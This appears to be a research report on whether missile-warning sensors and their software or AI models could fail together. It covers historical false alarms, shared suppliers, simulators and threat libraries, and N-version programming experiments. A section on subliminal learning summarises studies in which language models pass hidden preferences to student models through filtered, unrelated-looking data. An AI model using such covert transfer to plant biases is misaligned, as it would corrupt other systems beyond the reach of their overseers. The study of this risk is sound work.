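The official reports attribute the four conferences of 1979 and 1980 to the computer failures, the Soviet exercise and an alarm on 3 October 1979, when a radar in Oregon mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine missile. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, described listening to NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system". The duty officer at the Pentagon decided against a higher-level conference because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Another sensor of the same type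 was a useful check here because the error was limited to one radar's reading of one object.

Barrett and colleagues probably overestimate how often satellites and radars raised the same false alarm. They assumed that at each threat assessment conference a second type of sensor had confirmed the first one's warning, but only one radar had reported a missile in October 1979, and no sensor had in the two computer failures.

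The table is also an unreliable measure of computer faults, because it counts meetings rather than faults. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computers or communications equipment might send false information two or three times a year. Nobody had kept records of these incidents before June 1980.

### Did redundancy work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 "the total system worked properly", because people recognised the computer's error and prevented any irrevocable reaction. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised the alarms as false within two or three minutes, and that human safeguards would catch all such alarms. The record supports them on one point. In both computer failures, officers used sensor data that had not passed through the faulty equipment.

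Others were less reassured. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that the same faults could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. If the calls to Brzezinski did take place in June, the false report reached the White House even though the command posts recognised it as false. Hart and Goldwater themselves asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had arrived just before it.

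Both readings fit the evidence. The sensors gave real protection in 1979 and 1980, but the command posts that displayed NORAD's output seemed to be separate sources when they all relied on the same one. People's judgement also depended on what they could consult. The officers of 1980 could check the computer's output against sensor readings, whereas Petrov had only the satellite system and his own expectations. Analysts who see the data only through an AI tool would have less to consult than the officers of 1980 did.

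Satellites and radars did not both report the same false attack in any of the five cases. That is only weak evidence that they never will. Even if this never happened in the seven years Marsh's table covers, the true rate could be as high as about one every two years, at the 95 percent confidence level. The cases are also a selected sample, because the public knows only about alarms that governments disclosed or failed to keep secret. The alarm of 28 May 1980, for example, did not become public until 2012.

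None of these faults involved machine learning. They show that a shared component can mislead everyone who depends on it, but they can't be used to estimate how often trained models would fail together. The chip produced random numbers that experienced crews found implausible, whereas a model trained to recognise attacks could make errors that look much more like a real attack.

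## What do today's warning channels already share?

American infrared warning satellites increasingly rely on one ground system, and the company that supplies its processing software says it uses machine learning throughout. The same company now also works on the ground radars. Public contracts and audits do not show that the satellites and radars share a trained model, but they can't rule one out because they name suppliers far more often than they describe software.

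### One ground system for the infrared satellites

The system is called FORGE, short for Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution. Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, divides it into four parts:

- the **framework**, a common computing platform on which the other software runs
- **processing**, the applications that interpret the sensor data
- **command and control**, which operates the satellites
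- **relay ground stations**, which link the satellites to the ground systems

The Space Force wants FORGE to serve both its current Space Based Infrared System (SBIRS) satellites and new ones in geosynchronous, polar, medium and low orbits. According to Space Operations Command, the warning squadron at Buckley took over the hardware in April 2024 and accepted the mission data processing for operations on 23 September 2025. Griffith (2026) reports in *Firefly’s SciTec Strengthens Space Force Missile Warning With New GEO Sensor Data* that SciTec, which developed the processing, has since added more data from geosynchronous satellites.

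The clearest public sign that American missile warning already uses trained models comes from SciTec (2025). Its senior technical adviser on FORGE, Matt McHugh, described "AI/ML throughout the stack" and said the new processing made the system much more sensitive. He did not say which steps use trained models, what data they were trained on, or whether one model handles several types of satellite. The two Space Force announcements of the same delivery do not mention machine learning.

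BAE Systems supplies the command and control software under a $151 million contract (GovCon Wire, 2025). BAE Systems (2025) says the software will run several of the new satellites and that the SBIRS satellites will move onto it too. Officials expect it to be fully working in 2028 (Breaking Defense, 2025). A fault in this software could put several satellites out of contact at once, which would cause missed launches. False alarms are more likely to come from the processing software, because it determines what counts as a missile.

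### More satellites, less varied software

FORGE should make the warning system harder to disable. GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) describes the geosynchronous satellites as vulnerable because they are few and their positions are predictable. With satellites in several orbits, losing any one matters less. The Space Force also emphasises FORGE's cyber defences and its modular design, which lets engineers replace one part without rebuilding the rest.

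However, satellites in different orbits may depend on the same software to interpret what they detect. As in the beta-factor model, adding satellites would not remove a fault in that software. SciTec also advertises that it can deliver improvements continuously, so a faulty update could affect several types of satellite at about the same time. These are inferences from the design, not reports of actual failures.

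It is unclear how much of the processing the satellites share. SciTec won a contract for mission data processing in August 2022 and another for sensor-specific applications in March 2023, so some of the interpretation probably differs between satellites. The company has not described which parts are shared.

FORGE also serves people outside the warning squadron. Space Systems Command delivered the new capabilities to a centre at Buckley that monitors battlefields and gave an intelligence squadron its own FORGE workstation. An intelligence report would only weakly confirm a satellite warning if both relied on the same FORGE output.

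Other ground paths still exist. The first new geosynchronous satellites are due to use an interim ground system, which DefenseScoop (2025) says will eventually become part of FORGE. In April 2025 the Space Force accepted mobile ground stations for SBIRS. Space Systems Command says these stations replace 1960s-era systems. The mobile stations could keep working if an attack destroyed the fixed sites, but it is unclear whether their processing software differs from FORGE's.

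Warning satellites have become less varied. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026. The program had provided infrared warning since the 1970s, using an older design than SBIRS. GAO describes the next geosynchronous satellites as more sensitive than SBIRS but built around a similar architecture.

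### Many contractors in low orbit

The low-orbit satellites come from a wider range of companies. The Space Development Agency, part of the Space Force, is building a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites to detect and track missiles and relay the data. Northrop Grumman and L3Harris are building the tracking satellites for the first operational group. L3Harris, Lockheed Martin and Sierra Space are building those for the second.

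According to GAO, a computer on each tracking satellite filters out unwanted background signals and joins the remaining detections into a two-dimensional track. The satellite contractor's own ground system receives the track and passes it to a common ground system built by General Dynamics. The common system sends the two-dimensional tracks to military users and also combines tracks from different satellites into three-dimensional ones.

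The fusion program is therefore a shared component, whichever company built the satellites. But users should also receive the two-dimensional tracks from before the fusion, which could help them notice an error in the fusion. General Dynamics will probably keep this role. In July 2026 it won a contract worth up to $400 million for the third group's ground segment, according to the Department of War's *Contracts for July 24, 2026* (2026).

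The satellites' software may be less varied than the list of contractors suggests. GAO found that several contractors in the first two operational groups use the same provider for their infrared sensors and clutter-suppression algorithms. Pentagon officials, however, described each contractor's sensor as unique, with its own algorithm. The provider may therefore be supplying different versions, and GAO does not establish how much code or data they share. A common provider can use lessons from the earlier demonstration satellites to improve later ones, but the same process could give several contractors' satellites the same weaknesses.

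The Pentagon's testers told GAO that they were concerned about suppressing clutter and tracking dim objects from low orbit, where the satellites move very fast relative to the ground. Pentagon officials called detection in heavy clutter the most uncertain aspect of these satellites. The Space Development Agency replied that its demonstration contractors had shown several times that their algorithms could suppress clutter for a range of targets. Heavy clutter may be an example of the hard scenes in Eckhardt and Lee's model, where even separately written programs tend to fail together.

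GAO's audit also shows how different company names can hide a shared supplier. By July 2025, only two of the four demonstration contractors, SpaceX and York, had linked their satellites by laser in orbit. Both had bought their laser terminals from the same subcontractor, Tesat, so GAO gave the result less weight as evidence that equipment from different makers could work together.

The low-orbit network is also immature. The agency began launching the first operational group in September 2025, before it had finished testing the ground system. According to GAO, the agency had not yet shown that the satellites could detect a launch without an operator telling them where to look. The agency expects full capability only with the third group, which it plans to begin launching in 2029.

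### The false-track filter

The most detailed public account of machine learning in missile warning concerns a filter for false tracks. *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023), an article from Space Systems Command, describes the problem the filter was meant to solve. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events each month, and there are some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. Together, these figures imply only five or six real events a month. Space launches alone are more frequent than that, so the two figures may not count the same things.

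The filter examines dozens of features of each track, such as its motion, speed and altitude, and classifies the track as real or false in real time. Its developers used logs from the operational system. In a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, they found that it could remove 80 percent of the false ones without discarding a real event, though this result is weaker if the study included few real events. Operators would still face about 240 false alarms for every real event after that reduction.

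Northrop Grumman developed the filter for the geosynchronous SBIRS satellites, according to Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*. C4ISRNET reports that the filter could also be used with other infrared systems.

A filter of this kind would be shared by all the satellites whose tracks it screens. Its most serious error would be to discard a real launch, which it might do even if two satellites had seen the launch from different angles. Letting a false track through is less serious, because operators would have seen that track without the filter. Sodders describes the filter as working only on infrared tracks, so a radar should still be able to detect a missile whose track the filter had discarded.

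It is unclear whether the filter ever entered service. The Space Force planned to accept it for operations by the end of March 2025 but does not appear to have publicly confirmed doing so. Six months after that date, the warning squadron began using SciTec's processing. FORGE may have replaced or absorbed the filter, or the two may be running side by side.

### The ground radars

The radars are about to become more alike. The Space Force plans to replace hardware and software at eight warning and surveillance radars, some dating from the 1970s. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force to Overhaul Key Early Warning, Surveillance Radars Around the World* reports that the work covers everything from the antennas to the data processors. The eight include the five early warning radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts, and another radar in North Dakota.

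On 17 July 2026 the Pentagon announced contracts with Raytheon ($309 million), SciTec ($94 million) and WildStar ($20 million). According to the Department of War's *Contracts for July 17, 2026* (2026), the three companies will create "a common architecture and design" for the upgrade. LeoLabs, which operates commercial radars that track objects in orbit, has since joined SciTec's part of the work (LeoLabs, 2026).

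A common design should make the radars easier to maintain and improve. It could also weaken the check that helped in October 1979, when no second radar confirmed the Oregon radar's false alarm. If two radars ran the same processing software and observed the same object, they might make the same mistake.

It is unclear whether the upgraded radars will use trained models. ExecutiveBiz's *Space Force Selects Raytheon, SciTec & WildStar for $423M in Radar Digitization* lists better object classification among the upgrade's aims, but engineers can write a classifier with fixed rules or train one on data. The upgrade will be slow. The current contracts run until April 2028, the first phase covers at most four radars, and the Space Force expects to start on the others in fiscal 2030.

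At least one newer radar, the Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska, is not among the eight due for the upgrade. The Space Force accepted it in December 2025, according to Combat Forces Command.

### What a shared supplier shows

SciTec now supplies processing for the infrared satellites and works on the radar upgrade. In April 2025 it won the $259 million contract to complete the FORGE framework, according to Space Systems Command. Raytheon, which helped develop the original framework, is also involved in both the satellite and radar work. SAIC holds a contract to maintain the warning radars, as SpaceNews reports, and will integrate the third group of low-orbit satellites with their ground system.

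Shared ownership adds little to these links. Firefly Aerospace, which builds rockets and spacecraft, completed its purchase of SciTec in November 2025 and runs it as a subsidiary (Firefly Aerospace, 2025). Raytheon belongs to RTX, while BAE Systems and Northrop Grumman are separate companies.

A shared supplier is a reason to check for shared software, but it isn't evidence of a shared model. Infrared images and radar echoes are very different, and SciTec may use separate teams and code for each. The radar contract notice doesn't specify whether SciTec will write any of the software that decides what a radar has detected.

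Warning channels from different suppliers may still share software. SciTec says the government owns FORGE's software baseline so that the Space Force does not depend on one vendor. The Space Force could therefore give the same code to another company. FORGE also uses commercial and open-source software, which other systems may use too. An investigator would have to compare the code and training data to find out whether two channels share a model, and the public documents contain neither.

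### The people and systems that combine the reports

One Space Force unit, Mission Delta 4, operates both the infrared satellites and two types of ground radar. Its crews could therefore share training, procedures or mistaken instructions, though this is an inference from the organisation chart. The crews work in different squadrons and at different sites, and having a common commander doesn't change what their sensors measure.

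The system NORAD uses to assess an attack combines the satellite and radar reports. An older article from Beale Air Force Base, *$866M contract sustains 6 missile warning radars*, lists that system among the recipients of the radar data, along with the Pentagon's command centre and Strategic Command. It does not specify whether those two receive the data directly or only through NORAD, an arrangement that was the weakness in 1980. It is unclear whether NORAD's correlation software includes trained models.

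The same is true of the command software for Golden Dome, the new American missile defence programme. SciTec has a contract under Golden Dome, but talkSatellite's *Firefly Aerospace Subsidiary SciTec Receives Agreement to Advance Space Force’s Space-Based Missile* (2026) describes it as work on space-based interceptors. If the command software used the same infrared tracks as NORAD, a warning from both would be little stronger evidence of an attack than a warning from NORAD alone. This is conjecture, because the interceptor contract doesn't specify which data the command software will use.

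Russia also has infrared satellites and ground radars, but this evidence comes from American contracts and audits, which don't show whether the Russian systems' software is shared or uses machine learning.

The table summarises what the warning channels share as of the end of 2026. "Shared" means that several channels use the component, whether or not it contains a trained model.

| Layer | Status | Evidence |
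|---|---|---|
| Physical sensing | Separate | Satellites detect heat, and radars detect echoes |
| Processing for infrared satellites | Partly shared, with more planned | FORGE is meant to serve satellites in several orbits, but some applications are specific to one sensor |
| Clutter suppression in low orbit | Shared provider, with unknown overlap in code | GAO found several contractors using one provider |
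| Track fusion in low orbit | Shared | General Dynamics builds the common ground system |
| False-track filter | Unknown | Northrop Grumman developed it for several SBIRS satellites, but its entry into service is unconfirmed |
| Satellite command and control | Sharing planned | BAE Systems is to run SBIRS and several newer satellites with the same software |
| Processing for ground radars | Sharing planned, with current overlap unknown | Three companies are creating a common design |
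| Models or training data used for both infrared and radar | Unknown | SciTec and Raytheon work on both, but no cited document describes a common model |
| Operating unit | Shared | Mission Delta 4 runs the satellites and two types of radar |
| NORAD's correlation system | Shared, with unknown use of trained models | Satellite and radar reports both go to it |
| Golden Dome command software | Unknown | SciTec's known contract covers interceptors |
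| Russian warning software | Unknown | The American documents do not cover it |

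## How could shared training data or a shared base model make different sensors err together?

Programs that interpret infrared images and radar echoes could learn the same mistake, even though the two kinds of data are very different. The mistake could come from shared simulated training data, labels that one sensor supplied for the other, a common base model, or code from the same vendor. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, proposes that safety engineers treat AI as a dependent failure mode instead of assuming independence. No government has published a test of this dependence in missile warning, so its strength there is unknown. The evidence comes from other trained systems, such as drone detectors, imaging radars and language models.

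### Shared simulators and threat libraries

No large nuclear missile attack has ever happened, so there are no recordings of one. Developers have data from test launches, space launches and regional wars. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, notes that American missile defences operated through the 12-day war of 2025. But a regional war doesn't show what a mass attack by intercontinental missiles would look like, so developers also use synthetic data from a simulator.

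A simulator needs a threat library, which describes missiles and other objects by features such as size, flight path and motor burn time. It uses these descriptions to calculate what a sensor would record. Infrared and radar simulators calculate different things, but both can use the same library. If the library leaves out an object, neither detector (the program trained to interpret a sensor's data) will have been trained on examples of it. When the object appears, each detector will classify it by its resemblance to something else. Both might classify a new missile as harmless, or a harmless new rocket as a missile. If the detectors can only answer "attack" or "no attack", they will always agree when both are wrong about an event.

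Developers of American infrared systems already share a simulator called ASSET. Space Systems Command says it generates synthetic data for machine learning and algorithm testing because real data are often limited. ASSET supports FORGE, new medium-orbit warning satellites and several other infrared programmes. The Space Force's laboratory for infrared warning tools also offers companies a common set of synthetic data for developing algorithms, according to Payload's *Space Force Turns to TAP Labs to Bridge Tech Gaps*. Competing companies that train on these data could end up with the same gaps. Neither example shows that infrared and radar detectors share training data.

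Missile defence is a closer precedent for using one library of threat models across different kinds of equipment. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2019) describes how the Missile Defense Agency builds detailed models of enemy missiles and assigns them to parts of its system as design requirements and test cases. Pentagon policy generally requires the Defense Intelligence Agency to validate such models, but GAO found that the Missile Defense Agency had not validated any it had built since 2004. Intelligence officials worried that engineers' judgements in the models could make the defences perform well or badly for reasons unrelated to the real threat. The Missile Defense Agency replied that intelligence agencies could not build models fast enough for its needs.

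GAO's audit covered design and testing, not the training of detectors, but a flaw could spread through training in the same way. It would also be hard to find, because a test that used the same flawed model would not reveal it. In 2022 the Missile Defense Agency and the intelligence agencies set up a joint programme to build and validate threat models, and GAO has closed its recommendations. Joint models should be more accurate. They could also leave fewer separate descriptions of each missile, so any remaining error would reach more systems, though this is an inference.

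In fiscal 2024, DOT&E, the Pentagon's testing office, still listed realistic threats in testing and accredited simulations among the top five challenges for missile defence. Sherman (2025) reported in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap* that the Missile Defense Agency had withdrawn funding from a simulation project.

### What experiments with simulated data show

In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) trained models to recognise ten types of military vehicle in images from an airborne radar. Two simulators generated the training data from the same three-dimensional vehicle models. On real radar images, the models trained on data from one simulator were right 80.58 percent of the time, and those trained on data from the other were right 86.35 percent of the time. The simulators' different approximations alone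 therefore changed accuracy by almost six percentage points.

Training on data from both simulators raised accuracy to 87.91 percent, with only about a ninth fewer errors than training on data from the better simulator alone. Both simulators used the same vehicle models and similar radar physics, so adding the second would not correct a flaw in the vehicle models or the physics. But some of the remaining errors probably have nothing to do with simulation. The models trained on both sets of data mistook a fifth of the images of T-72 tanks for T-62s, which look very similar.

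A simulator can also cause errors by leaving out a background. Radar waves bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so rough ground changes the echo. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) reports that ignoring this variation cut accuracy by more than 4 percent. The researchers then simulated 30 ground surfaces for each of 21,600 images, and models trained on the full set reached 87 percent accuracy. Engineers can therefore repair an omission once they know about it.

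A new missile is harder to prepare for because its design may differ from anything in the library. Other researchers had reached almost 95 percent accuracy on a dataset whose simulated vehicles closely matched the real ones. When Camus and colleagues tried the same methods in a slightly less favourable scenario, accuracy fell to 66 percent.

Infrared detectors have a similar problem. For *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026), Liiv, Soodla and colleagues generated 20,000 simulated infrared images of drones. Detectors trained only on these images performed poorly on real thermal images, but adding 100 real images of drones improved them substantially. Nobody could collect real images of a missile that has never flown. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026), a review, describes the same loss of accuracy as common in object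 detection, a field that also uses synthetic data for radar.

These experiments support the claim that gaps in simulated data cause errors in radar models and, separately, in infrared models. None of them trained both kinds of detector from one library and counted how often both were wrong together. The sensors also differ from those used in missile warning, where radars track distant objects rather than image parked tanks.

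### Labels that cross between channels

A detector usually learns from labelled examples, such as radar tracks marked "missile" or "not a missile". Labelling by hand is slow, and Liiv and colleagues describe it as prone to error for small airborne targets. If a satellite and a radar observe the same launches, developers could save time by using the satellite's classifications to label the radar data. The radar detector would then learn to reproduce those classifications, including the wrong ones.

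This would happen only if the satellite's mistakes followed a pattern and the radar data contained something that identified the misjudged events. Scattered mistakes would give the radar detector nothing consistent to learn. If the satellite misclassified sunlit clouds as missiles, the radar detector would have no missile-like echo to associate with the label. But if the satellite misclassified a certain type of research rocket as a missile, every launch of that rocket would also produce a recognisable echo that the detector could learn to associate with the label.

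Suppose a satellite's software wrongly labels 90 of 100 launches of this rocket as missile launches, and all 100 look much the same on radar. A radar detector trained on those labels would fit them best by classifying all 100 as missile launches. Both channels would then raise the same false alarm in 90 of the 100 launches. The radar detector would be wrong every time, but it would score 90 percent if the developers tested it against the satellite's labels.

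This mechanism has the weakest evidence of the four. It is unclear whether any country uses satellite classifications to label radar data, or the reverse. The developers of the false-track filter for American infrared satellites used logs from the operational system. If radar reports were used to help decide which of those tracks were real, radar errors could have entered the filter's training data, but this is conjecture.

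The nearest experiments use language models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained a "teacher" model to prefer bears. A "student" model then wrote text on other subjects, and the researchers trained it to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next word. They screened the text for references to bears, but the students still acquired the preference, including in 26 of 30 pairs in which the teacher and student came from different base models. In a related test, the effect fell sharply when the researchers excluded animal names from the teacher's probabilities. Most of the bias therefore seems to have passed through the teacher's probabilities, which are comparable to labels. However, a language model's preference for bears is very different from a detector's mistake about a radar echo.

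### Inherited flaws of a base model

A base model converts an image or a text into a long list of numbers that represent its features. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on data for their own task. If the base model produces almost the same numbers for a missile and a space rocket, two detectors adapted from it will both start out unable to tell them apart. Fine-tuning can correct this if the new data include enough examples of both. Rare events may provide too few examples, and both detectors could then keep the flaw.

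One base model can serve very different sensors. In earth observation, for example, developers have trained single models on both radar and optical satellite images. These models work on images, so they would need changes to handle a warning radar's tracks. No public document shows that a missile-warning system uses such a model.

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, tested whether a base model's weaknesses carry over to different tasks. They added a small trainable layer to each of eight image models to adapt it to four tasks: recognising everyday objects, types of land in satellite images, handwritten digits and clothing. VGG16 and VGG19 led to fewer errors on all four tasks than ResNet50 and ResNet101, so the choice of base model affected performance even on unrelated tasks.

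This evidence is limited because Li and colleagues compared average error rates and each task had its own images, so the experiment could not show whether two detectors would be wrong about the same event. A poor base model could make both warning channels less accurate without making their errors coincide more often than they would by chance.

A common origin can also be easy to overlook. Liiv and colleagues compared three families of infrared detector with quite different designs, all first trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. A buyer who chose detectors from two of these families for diversity would still get the same early training data in both.

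### Subliminal learning

Models can also pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues reported it in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats their experiment. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student, which had the same base model as the teacher, then named the teacher's favourite animal more often than before when asked for its own favourite.

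In missile warning, a developer might use one channel's model to generate training data for another channel's model. If both came from the same base model, the first could pass a bias to the second even if the data looked harmless and had been filtered. Nobody has shown this with detectors.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues call it a fragile artefact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended heavily on the instructions that accompanied each question. In one test, the student named the wolf in 8.9 percent of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4 percent of answers when the instructions matched those used in training, and in 12.9 percent when there were no instructions.

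However, Tang and colleagues found the effect even when they trained the whole model. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. This is evidence against the argument in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student must share their starting weights. A shared base model did make the effect much stronger when the students learned from numbers. In one family of small models, 97 percent of students with the same base model as their teacher showed a stronger preference than any untreated student, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19 percent of students showed a stronger preference than any untreated student, and the median gain was 0.8 points. But when the students learned from the teacher's probabilities,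 a shared base model gave no consistent advantage.

The effect can also cross from one type of data to another. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues trained 56 student models on number sequences alone. In 53 of them, the internal representation of unrelated images moved towards the teacher's favourite subject. An image generator that used such a student to interpret its prompts drew the teacher's favourite animal about 4 to 9 percentage points more often, depending on the animal and prompt. Favourite colours and artistic styles hardly appeared more often. In these students, one language model processed both words and images, so the result doesn't show that a bias would pass between separate infrared and radar detectors.

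### One vendor's code or update

Other software cleans and rescales data before a detector receives them. Liiv and colleagues cite research showing that one routine step, converting thermal images from 16 bits to 8, can materially affect detection. The conversion reduces 65,536 possible brightness levels to 256. If it gives a faint plume and the background around it the same level, a detector that receives the converted image cannot separate them, so two infrared detectors would both miss the plume even if they had separate training data. Radar data need different processing, but the radar and infrared channels could use the same code for general tasks such as timing, coordinates or the threshold for reporting a track.

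A faulty update that reaches several channels would also make their errors more frequent during the same period. Suppose two channels each normally err once in 1,000 cases, independently of each other. An update then makes each err once in 10 cases for one day, until engineers remove it. On that day, the channels err together in one case in 100 instead of one in a million. Over the whole year, they err together about 18 times as often as someone would calculate from their average error rates by assuming independence.

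The best evidence for this mechanism comes from June 1980, when a faulty NORAD device sent false attack data to several command posts. A trained model's output could spread through shared software in the same way.

Engineers can reduce the risk by running new software beside the old. According to SpaceWar, they tested the FORGE framework against real events alongside older systems before a Space Force centre adopted it. Such a trial should reveal an update that misreads ordinary launches, but it can't show how the software would handle an attack unlike any event during the trial. SciTec says the Space Force bought FORGE's components through separate competitions instead of buying the whole system from one vendor. This limits how much of the system one company controls, but it doesn't limit how many satellites each component serves.

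### A hypothetical space launch

In an invented case, a country tests a new space rocket from a ship at sea. The rocket burns solid fuel, so it accelerates quickly and its first motors burn out early, as they do in many missiles. It then coasts for several minutes before a final motor puts its satellite into orbit.

A second country watches with infrared satellites and a radar. Different companies built the two detectors using different simulators, but both simulators relied on the same threat library. All the space rockets in that library use liquid fuel, rise slowly from known launch sites and burn almost continuously until they reach orbit.

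The satellites detect a short, bright plume over the open ocean. The closest match in the infrared detector's training data is a submarine-launched missile, so the detector reports one. A few minutes later, the radar detects a solid body coasting. The rocket's path leads back to Earth until its final motor fires, and the predicted impact point is in the second country. The radar detector also reports a submarine-launched missile.

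Officers now have matching reports from two sensors that rely on different physics. Both sensors measured the rocket correctly, but both detectors misidentified it because of the same gap in the library. The radar detector would report a missile whether this was an attack or a space launch, so its report should hardly change the odds. Officers who assumed the errors were independent would instead take it as strong confirmation.

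A separate library for the radar might have included rockets that coast before their final burn. The radar detector could then have identified a space launch, and the disagreement between the detectors would have alerted the officers to a problem. Separate libraries would not guarantee this, because the rocket is new and both teams might have overlooked this kind of flight.

The officers could still discover the mistake in other ways. They might receive advance notice of the launch, although the Russian radar crew did not in 1995. They might doubt that a real attack would consist of one missile, as Petrov doubted an attack of five. Once the final motor fired, they would also be able to tell that the rocket was going into orbit, though by then they might already have reported an attack.

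### What different physics still protects against

Infrared sensors and radars rely on different physics, which gives strong protection against shared errors when one of them has nothing to detect, as with sunlight on clouds or a rocket stage falling out of orbit. A shared threat library would not change that, and it would not make electrical noise in an infrared sensor appear in a radar's data.

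Using sensors with different physics gives much weaker protection when both detect a real object and the mistake is about what the object is. In Strategic Command's terms, it helps more with detection than with discrimination. Shared training data, labels and base models can all affect discrimination in both channels.

Using sensors that rely on different physics also can't prevent false data from entering through shared hardware or software after the sensors have made their measurements, as happened in 1979 and 1980.

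## Do separately developed programs and models make the same mistakes?

Separately developed programs and models often fail on the same cases, even when they share no code or known base model. Researchers have found this in programs written by students, programs written by AI, and language models from competing companies. Combining several of them usually reduces errors, but by much less than it would if their errors were independent. Nearly all of this evidence comes from programs and models that received the same input, so it applies more directly to two detectors that interpret infrared data than to an infrared detector and a radar detector.

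### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known experiment, in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar echoes, judge whether they came from a threat and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases before it entered the experiment.

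The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Each case required 241 results, including the launch decision, and even one wrong result counted as a failure. A failure was therefore not always a false alarm or a missed attack.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed in about 700 of the million cases. If programs with these failure rates failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once.

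That tenfold excess understates the overlap, because each case counts once, whether two programs failed on it or eight. Two programs picked at random failed together in about 13 cases per million, 36 times as often as independent programs would have. This reflects an average correlation between two programs' errors of only about 0.02.

Pairs of programs also differed widely in how often they failed together. One program from California failed 97 times, and a particular program from Virginia failed in 94 of those cases too. Another Californian program failed 260 times, but never in the same case as any of the nine Virginian programs. Knowing only that two programs had different authors was therefore not enough to predict how much their failures would overlap.

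About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. This fault caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, because the rest of their code differed. The first program failed in every case where the second did. Knight and Leveson attributed such faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, and thought none came from an unclear specification.

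### The dispute over the experiment

The result cast doubt on N-version programming, a method in which several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped propose the method, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for its casual programming process, small task and inadequate testing. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and pointed to their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Six teams there wrote programs with 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

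Knight and Leveson pointed out in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also found no evidence that the six-team experiment had tested for independence. The experiment had counted identical faults, but different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Its 64-page specification also prescribed algorithms in detail, which left the teams less room to differ.

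Their best evidence was a second experiment, in which a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, tested 20 programs from four universities. The teams that wrote the programs had used a development method close to UCLA's, but the group still rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

The critics had a point about scale, since a student's short program is very different from a large professional system. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the application they had tested and said that voting might still be worthwhile. Butler and Finelli objected more broadly to relying on independence. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they argued that experiments cannot justify the assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires.

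### Programs written by AI

AI has made it easy to produce many versions of a program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to five coding agents, systems that use a language model to write, run and correct code. The agents used 23 models between them and wrote in three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests.

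In a million test cases, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The 21 programs that did fail form 210 pairs, and in 121 of these both programs failed on exactly the same cases. In 87 of those pairs, the two programs came from different coding agents.

One mistake in geometry caused most of the failures. The programs had to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. A less common fault came from the specification's ambiguous definition of an angle. All the programs depended on that specification, much as two detectors might depend on one threat library.

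Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for every group of three programs. The table compares their results with those of the two earlier experiments. The last column is calculated from the individual failure rates. For the NASA programs it is an upper limit, because only their average failure rate is available.

| Programs | Average failures of one program, per million cases | Average failures of a majority vote of three | Expected if failures were independent |
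|---|---|---|---|
| 27 by students (Knight and Leveson) | 702 | About 40 | About 1 |
| 20 by university teams (NASA) | About 6,000 | About 200 | At most about 110 |
| 48 by AI agents (Ron and colleagues) | 387 | 131 | About 0.3 |

Voting helped in all three experiments, but shared failures weakened its protection much more in some than in others. Among the AI-written programs, voting worked very well against a single bad program. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs shared.

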